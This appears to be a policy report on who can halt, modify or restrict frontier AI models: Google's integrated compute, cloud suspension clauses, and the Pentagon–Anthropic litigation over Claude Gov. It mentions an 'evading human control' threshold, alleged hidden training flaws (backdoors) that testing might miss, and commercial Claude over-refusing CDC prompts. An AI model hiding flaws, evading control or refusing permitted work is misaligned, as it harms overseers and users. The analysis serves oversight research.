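| Further training | No, although Google must judge the security of the weights adequate |
| Ordinary use by Google's staff | No |
| High-risk internal use, such as automating AI research | Yes, if the model reaches a threshold for AI research or for evading human control |
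| Release outside Google | Yes, if the model reaches any of the thresholds |

One threshold in the framework describes a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Google could keep training such a model without safeguards on its use, provided the weights were secure enough. Google may also treat a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to release its own model, because the release would then add less risk to the public. That reasoning is logical for one release, but if every lab followed it, the least careful lab would set the standard for the rest.

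After a release, staff may revise the safety case and safeguards as they learn of incidents, and they must send important changes to the governance function. The framework contains no procedure or deadline for withdrawing a model, so Google's managers decide case by case whether to withdraw one.

### What Google gains and loses by owning both

An engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to a failing project with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute". Google could treat a dangerous project the same way. The people who understand the model and the people who run the computers all work for Pichai, and he could give the chips to another team the same day without breaking a contract with a cloud provider or paying a minimum bill for idle machines.

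Google also doesn't have to give another company a copy of Gemini to reach users. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis, and Google sells the models to businesses through its own cloud. Google can therefore switch off nearly all copies of Gemini. However, since April 2026 it has let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, where Google's staff may have less access. Google also gives away the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, and cannot recall the copies people have downloaded more than 900 million times.

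A halt could be financially easier for Google than for a specialised lab. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. But Google has built Gemini into Search and other products, so withdrawing a widely used version could disrupt much of the company at once.

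Google has no partner that can refuse. Its agreement with the Pentagon lets the military use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, had earlier sent Hassabis a proposal on the subject. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. Turner resigned in June. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Without the text of the ethics agreement, outsiders can't check whether the deal broke a contract or only an understanding.

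Employees still have some power because they can leave. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, to Anthropic. But a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would be less effective at Google, because no outside company has a licence to Gemini comparable to the one that let Microsoft offer OpenAI's employees access to the models they had built.

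Some of DeepMind's London staff tried to form a union in May, partly to regain influence over such contracts. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A recognised union could make Google negotiate, but it would be unusual for a union to win a veto over the release of a model.

### Microsoft's own models and the SpaceX merger

Microsoft already owned the computers and moved toward integration by developing its own models. Suleyman, who left Google in 2022 and came to Microsoft from Inflection, runs its AI division. In August 2025 the division introduced MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. Microsoft planned to use the model for some text requests in Copilot, its assistant, which had relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Microsoft has since released more MAI models, most recently in November 2026.

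When Microsoft replaces a partner's model with an MAI model, it owns the weights as well as the computers that run them, so it can retrain or withdraw the model without consulting anyone or checking a licence. The replacement also strengthens Microsoft's bargaining position with OpenAI, even if the MAI model is somewhat worse, because simple tasks such as summarising an email may not need the best model. Microsoft still depends on partners for the most demanding work, so it is less independent than Google.

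SpaceX took over xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk already ran both companies. xAI owned both its models' weights and large data centres before the deal, although people often describe it as a merger of AI and infrastructure. The merger mainly gave an expensive lab access to the money and investors of a rocket and satellite business.

Three months later, SpaceX agreed to rent one of those data centres to Anthropic, a competitor. Google likewise rents computers to Anthropic while training Gemini. Both companies evidently treat some of their compute as a generic asset that may earn more from another lab than from their own. Common ownership lets a company keep its chips for its own models but doesn't require it to.

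The merger did little to add a check on Grok. Musk has claimed a right to take computers back from Anthropic if its AI harms humanity, but no cloud provider could take back the computers that run Grok in SpaceX's own data centres.

### Labs that acquire their own computers

OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to reduce their dependence on cloud companies. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was designing its own chips with Broadcom and planned to install 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029, more than five times the power it was using for AI at the end of 2025. Through Anthropic Direct, Anthropic gets chips outside its competitors' clouds.

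These plans remove the supplier that worries a lab most, a cloud provider with a competing model, but the lab still depends on others. OpenAI will need Broadcom for engineering and a manufacturer such as TSMC to make the chips, and a chip designed for one lab's software is harder to replace with another company's. If the lab borrows to buy chips, its lender may also gain the right to control them under certain conditions.

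Google also depends on outside manufacturers for its chips, but it can pay for data centres from the profits of its other businesses. A lab that has to borrow against future sales of its models to pay for them depends less on cloud providers but more on lenders. If a halt interrupted those sales, the lab could lose its computers as well.

### One owner or two companies able to refuse

People who favour a single owner can point to the test of Bing in India, after which Microsoft and former OpenAI staff gave conflicting accounts of who had approved what. With one owner, a court or regulator knows whom to hold responsible. One owner also weighs losses to both sides of the business, which makes a halt more likely in some cases and less likely in others. We can show this by extending the earlier example of the lab and the cloud provider. The figures are what each would gain or lose by keeping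 a dangerous model running.

| Who bears most of the harm | Lab | Cloud provider | One owner of both | One owner's decision | Two companies, if either can halt and they make no deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab | −2 | +3 | +1 | Continue | Halt |
| The cloud provider | +1 | −2 | −1 | Halt | Halt |
| The public | +2 | +2 | +4 | Continue | Continue |

If two companies can each halt the model, it stops whenever either would lose by running it, whereas a single owner stops it only when its two businesses would lose overall. Separate vetoes therefore cause more halts, including some that the public would not want. If the companies can pay each other, they will tend to make the same decision as a single owner. Neither arrangement helps in the last row, where most of the harm falls on outsiders.

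The better argument for one owner is speed. Google could act within minutes once its managers were convinced a model was dangerous, while a cloud provider might spend days establishing whether a lab's model was. But managers may be slower to accept that when their company is behind. Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro by August 2026, and one engineer described 60-hour weeks to Nolan. An outside company can also notice a danger and report it, as Amazon reportedly did with Anthropic's Fable 5. Google's researchers could find a similar problem in Gemini, but their warnings would go to the executives responsible for releasing it.

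Google, which owns its computers, held back Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI, which relies on cloud companies, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so owning the computers does not seem to have been decisive. The leaders of both labs wanted the restrictions. Separate ownership matters more when a lab's leaders don't want a restriction, and then only if the cloud company can stop every important copy of the model and is willing to lose the revenue.

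*Should we break up Google DeepMind* argues for separating the lab from Google, mainly to protect competition, and cites Kustomer, a company of similar size that Facebook bought and later spun out. A separated DeepMind would have to rent computers, probably from Google at first because it has built its models around Google's chips. The hold-up problem would return, and Google could cut the lab off but no longer direct it. The public would gain a second company able to refuse, but that company would also have a new reason to use this power to raise prices.

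Hassabis has since proposed a standards body for frontier labs within the US government, similar to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Unlike the ethics board that DeepMind reportedly negotiated before its sale to Google, this body would not depend on a private agreement. It would have the same authority over labs that own their computers as over labs that rent them.

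## The Pentagon and Claude: a model run by its customer

When the US military runs Claude on its classified networks, Anthropic still owns the weights, but it cannot see what the model is doing or switch it off. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out over two possible uses of the model. The lawsuits that followed produced sworn evidence about who controls a copy running outside its lab. Labs and cloud providers usually publish very little about this.

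### How the Pentagon got Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

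Anthropic delivers the weights to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and a cloud provider supplies the computers. The court papers don't name the provider, but LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) identifies it as Amazon Web Services, whose parent company has invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic with these limits in place, then gave it a Top Secret clearance.

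### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered staff to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say over military operations beyond what the law already requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, accused the company of seeking an "operational veto". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Making an officer wait on the phone during an attack would be a textbook case of hold-up, even if Anthropic wanted nothing in return. Anthropic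 denied ever asking for a role in approving operations.

Michael also worried about a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a military contractor about a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The executive had questioned the use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

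Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. It objected to mass surveillance partly because Congress had written the law before AI could assemble scattered information about millions of people, so surveillance might be lawful and still do great harm.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Judge Lin pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the "supply chain risk" label would treat it as a danger to national security. Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the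 Department of War* (2026), but agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both men still allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months while phasing it out.

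### Who controlled the running copy

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he said the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that the company could not do it. Anthropic has no remote off switch, and its staff cannot log in to the Pentagon's systems or read military users' prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring system cannot block an answer.

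Anthropic can't send small updates to a deployed model either. It has to train a new version that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider test each version before it goes into use. LLMBase reports that both must approve a new version. According to Judge Lin's order, both test it and the Pentagon approves it.

The government did not challenge this evidence. In another declaration on March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off, and the government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The table shows who could do what to the copy on the classified network. The entries for the cloud provider are partly inferred, because its contract with the Pentagon is not public.

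| | Halt | Modify | Restrict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon | Yes | Can probably change the software and instructions around the model; no evidence that it can retrain it | Yes, by choosing the users and tasks |
| Cloud provider | Probably, by switching off its machines, but it might break its contract | No evidence that it can | Possibly, through users' accounts |
| Anthropic | No | Only by training a new version that the Pentagon accepts | Only on paper, through its usage policy |

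This arrangement limits what Anthropic can do about an unsafe model. Going by Ramasamy's evidence, Anthropic could not have switched off a copy on a classified network the way it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. If it discovered that such a copy was dangerous, it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement. The Pentagon would have strong reason to act if the fault endangered its own troops, but less if it endangered people the military was watching or attacking.

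### The power Anthropic kept

Anthropic has the most influence over a model before it delivers the weights, because training largely determines what the model will refuse to do. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov is less likely to refuse sensitive work. Anthropic could in principle train a future version to refuse more, but the Pentagon might notice this in testing and reject it.

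The company can also refuse to supply new versions. The old version would still work but would soon fall behind, much as IBM's copy of DOS would have without Microsoft's later work. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, regarded this as a serious dependence, writing that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

Anthropic's third power, its contract, was the weakest in practice. A supplier can sue a customer that breaks its terms, but it first has to learn of the breach. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and any evidence of a breach would probably have been classified.

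After the government dropped its claim about a remote switch, it argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version by hiding a flaw in it during training. Judge Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon tests each version on the kinds of tasks planned for it, decides when to deploy it, and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

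That is a good answer to the charge against Anthropic, but it is less reassuring about AI models in general. Testers cannot try every prompt, and a lab that wanted to hide a flaw would know roughly what the testers were looking for. So a customer with its own copy of the weights still has to trust the lab that trained the model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Pentagon has formal authority over which version it uses, but the lab keeps some real authority because it knows the model better.

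### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at the same time. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, and it filed both cases on March 9. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, argues that Congress wrote the second law with companies such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei in mind, and that no government had publicly used it against anyone before.

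| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect | Keeps a supplier out of national security systems | Keeps a supplier out of the department's technology contracts and subcontracts |
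| Does it require a hostile motive? | Judge Lin looked for signs of covert sabotage and found none | No, according to two of three judges |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California on March 26. Judge Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from somebody else. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

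The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing military purchases during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

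On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

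The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover Anthropic's shaping of Claude's behavior, which might cause Claude to refuse a task the Pentagon wanted done. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about the motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

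Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", meant deliberate and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until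 it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while civilian agencies are free to use it.

### What the cloud providers and OpenAI did

Hegseth's order of February 27 could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a customer would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the order, taken literally, forbade them to sell Claude or even to rent computers to Anthropic. The Pentagon might have shut down most of Anthropic's own service, which it could not switch off directly, by forcing these suppliers to choose between Anthropic and the military.

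The three companies read it more narrowly, and in early March each said it would keep offering Claude to customers for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Anthropic had argued from the start that the law allowed Hegseth to control only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The government eventually conceded that no law supported the wider ban, and Judge Lin struck it down.

The cloud providers had good commercial reasons to resist, and having several providers helped Anthropic. A lab with only one would have depended on how that company's lawyers interpreted a social media post.

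OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order, accepting the "all lawful purposes" principle that Anthropic had rejected. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

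These limits are weaker than Anthropic's. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and can change it. A ban on intentional surveillance may also not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater".

But OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. If the Pentagon lets those filters block requests on classified networks, OpenAI has a technical power over its models that Anthropic lacked.

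The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a problem for OpenAI. If a supplier's ability to make a model refuse a task is a supply chain risk, whatever the motive, then a filter that OpenAI controls seems to fit the definition better than a promise in Anthropic's contract. OpenAI may be safe from designation only as long as the Pentagon is happy with what the filter blocks.

### Ownership against possession

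Anthropic owned the weights, so in Grossman and Hart's theory it held the residual control rights, and its contract explicitly prohibited the two disputed uses. But if an officer had wanted to use Claude for one of them, Anthropic could not have prevented it and might never have known. Whoever ran the machines would have made the decision. Judge Lin's account contains no instance of the Pentagon breaking the limits, so this power remained hypothetical. Still, because of it, the Pentagon could have left the old contract alone if technical control had been its only worry.

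A contract that permits "all lawful uses" leaves the law to settle whatever the contract doesn't specify, but the law doesn't cover every case either. When no legislation addresses a new kind of surveillance, the government's own lawyers usually decide first whether it is allowed. The phrase therefore gives the Pentagon most of the residual control right, subject to review by courts that may not hear a case for years.

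The state also differs from the partners in Hart and Moore's theory because it can damage a supplier's business with other customers, while they can only stop dealing with each other. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

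Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $50 million every six months, less than 1 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. A young lab that depended on government work would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Whether elected governments should decide

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Military commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and if labs set the rules, a force that bought AI from four of them might have to follow four sets. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. In his view, a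 company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier the military cannot do without should not reserve control over lawful uses.

Those are strong reasons for the military to choose a different supplier, but they do not justify punishing the first one, especially when Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being officially labeled a threat to national security. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling and says it leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A lab that finds a danger in its model may keep quiet if a warning could cost it billions of dollars.

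Elections are also a weak check on government actions that voters cannot see. The Pentagon would have used Claude in secret, under its own interpretation of the law, and one of the disputed uses was surveillance of those voters. But letting Anthropic decide would have made the public's protection depend on one company's principles, and Google and OpenAI were willing to accept broader terms.

Congress could settle the question by writing limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into law for every supplier. That would keep the decision with elected officials without relying on the Pentagon to restrain itself. Someone outside the chain of command would still have to check how the military used its models, perhaps an inspector general with access to the risk scores that Claude Gov already records but Anthropic cannot see.

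## Cutting a customer off: what cloud contracts permit and laws require

Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer quickly and on its own judgment. American and European AI laws place nearly all their duties on labs. A cloud provider that hosts a dangerous model may therefore be allowed to switch it off but not required to.

### What the standard terms allow

AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to anyone else. This provision would easily cover a model that helps people break into computers. AWS can also suspend a customer for a material breach of the agreement, or if the customer's activity could expose AWS or a third party to liability.

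A customer that thinks AWS was wrong to suspend it has limited remedies. It may still owe fees for the period of the suspension. It can't claim compensation for lost profits or customers, and AWS caps any other compensation at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months.

AWS can end the agreement without giving a reason if it gives 30 days' notice. It can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official can make such a request without a court order or a statute to support it.

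Microsoft and Google have similar powers but promise to use them with a little more restraint. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from breaking the law, violating other people's rights or harming its services. It promises to suspend service only to the extent reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Google normally asks a customer to correct a violation and can suspend service if the customer doesn't do so within 24 hours. It can suspend service immediately if the law requires it or if the customer is endangering Google's network or other customers.

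Large labs almost certainly negotiate their own contracts. Anthropic is unlikely to have promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 if AWS could end the contract on 30 days' notice. But a provider has good reason to keep its emergency powers even in a negotiated contract, because one customer's security problem can spread to others.

AWS's standard terms give it no rights to a customer's content, which would include a lab's weights, beyond what it needs to provide the service. AWS also promises not to look at the content except to run the service or obey the law. After an ordinary termination, a customer that has paid its bills has 30 days to retrieve its data. AWS does not guarantee those 30 days if it ends the agreement because of a breach or at a government's request, so a lab needs a copy of its weights outside AWS.

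### Amazon and Parler

AWS had hosted Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, since 2018. According to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Parler removed as few posts as it could, and Amazon told it several times that some posts on the network violated AWS's acceptable-use policy. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS wrote that Parler posed "a very real risk to public safety" and that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. It did, and the network went offline.

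Parler sued AWS, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend, including a breach. Parler did not deny that its users had broken the rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

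Parler also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, a competitor that had left similar posts online. But AWS could not have suspended Twitter's main service because it did not host it, and Parler offered no evidence that the two companies had discussed the matter. The judge added that forcing AWS to host Parler again would put violent posts back online before Parler had a working system to remove them. She was deciding only whether AWS had to restore hosting during the lawsuit, and she did not dismiss Parler's claims.

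At the time of the ruling, Parler had only a basic website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Parler returned in mid-February with a small American host, about five weeks after AWS cut it off. A lab that needed hundreds of thousands of scarce chips would probably take longer to recover.

AWS has since softened its termination clause. Under the 2026 agreement, it generally has to suspend a customer and allow 30 days to fix the problem before terminating, unless the problem can't be fixed. But it can still suspend immediately, and a business that has to stay online constantly may not survive a month's suspension.

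A lab would probably contest the facts more than Parler did, because experts could disagree about whether a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon, whereas the judge could simply read Parler's posts. The lab would still face a difficult case, since AWS would only have to show that its judgment was reasonable, and the model would be offline during the dispute.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

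In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on August 15, and on September 25 it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

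Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers had used the company's own financial statements, emails and other business records, and had not looked at the customer's data. He said they had found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see under its privacy commitments.

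Microsoft told the ministry about its decision but has not said how much notice it gave. Press reports had already given Unit 8200 seven weeks' warning. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on AWS, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the sources are right, the surveillance continued after Microsoft stopped its own services from being used for it.

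Microsoft limited its cut-off and kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups urged it to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses. A provider can usually limit a cut-off this way when a customer has separate subscriptions. It would be harder if a lab used the same pool of chips for a dangerous model and several harmless ones, unless the lab helped to separate them.

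### Microsoft and Nayara

On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49 percent owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. A few days later, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's email and messaging services, Outlook and Teams, although nobody had accused the company of misusing Microsoft's services.

Nayara said it had received no warning and could not access its own data, although it had paid for its licences. It pointed out that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to enforce European sanctions. It sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, before the court ruled.

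Microsoft had reason to be cautious because it does a lot of business in Europe, and a fine for breaking sanctions could cost far more than one refiner's subscription was worth. A law that punished cloud providers for hosting a dangerous model, but not for cutting off a harmless one, would give them a similar reason to act too soon.

### Microsoft and Grok 4

A host can also refuse to offer a model in the first place. Microsoft added Grok 3, from Elon Musk's lab xAI, to its Foundry service in May 2025. In July, a day before xAI released Grok 4, the Grok chatbot praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The Verge reported in August that Microsoft's safety testers had found serious problems with Grok 4 and that Microsoft was offering it only to selected customers. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on Foundry at the end of September, with its own content filters on by default.

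The delay restricted Grok 4 for nearly twelve weeks but didn't halt it, because xAI was already selling the model through its own app and API from its own data centres. It did give Microsoft time to test the model and add safeguards before any business depended on it. Microsoft lost little by waiting because it had OpenAI's models to sell in the meantime, but a host would find it harder to refuse the best model on the market.

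### What a host can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for its machines, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can probably use this information to tell large-scale training from inference without reading the customer's data. In training, thousands of chips usually work together at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging large amounts of data as they adjust the same weights. Inference tends to rise and fall with the number of people using the model.

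The provider can also estimate the total amount of computing. Suppose a customer runs 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a training run might achieve only 40 percent of that. The total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is above the 10²⁶ operations at which several American laws and bills begin to apply. A lab could split the work between providers so that none sees the total. The total also doesn't show what the model can do, because a weather model might use as much computing as a language model, and an efficient lab might build a dangerous model with less. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot check what data a lab used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the lab's code and data.

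A lab may not want a provider to have that access, particularly if the provider is a competitor. Confidential computing, which Anthropic has studied, hides the weights and users' requests from the provider by decrypting them only inside a protected part of the chip. It works in several steps:

- The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
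- The lab checks the report to make sure that the chip is genuine and is running software the lab has approved.
- If so, the lab sends the key that decrypts the weights.
- The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there. Users' requests arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

The table compares what the host can do under three arrangements.

| | Host runs the model as a service, as on Bedrock | Lab rents the machines | Lab rents machines with confidential computing |
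| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See the customer's identity and total chip use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell training from inference | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Read requests and answers | Technically yes, within the limits of its contracts | Perhaps, but its contract normally forbids it | No, unless the protection fails |
| Copy the weights | Technically yes, but it may have no right to | Perhaps, but it has no right to | No, unless the protection fails |
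| Block one user of the model | Yes | No; the lab runs the accounts | No; the lab runs the accounts |
| Switch off the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Confidential computing therefore removes most of a host's power to modify a model, but the host can still halt it. The host is also less able to judge whether halting is justified, because it can no longer read requests to check for abuse. As a partial remedy, Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, the same technology might let a lab prove a particular fact to its host, such as that it ran a required test, without revealing anything else.

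In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider always has. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a dishonest employee or a hacker than against a determined cloud provider.

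### Cloud providers as regulators' helpers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud providers to help enforce AI rules. The providers would protect model weights from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify who customers were and what they were doing, and in some cases cut off those who broke the rules. Governments already use private companies this way. Banks have to identify their customers and watch for money laundering, and airlines have to check passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding.

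The United States had begun to set up the record-keeping part. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that were training very capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers, since an American lab could also build a dangerous model.

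President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its proposal. More recent measures have mostly aimed to keep advanced chips from China. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

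On November 15, the department went further and issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Customers must not use data centres in third countries to get around export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the rule's target as China's access to advanced computing.

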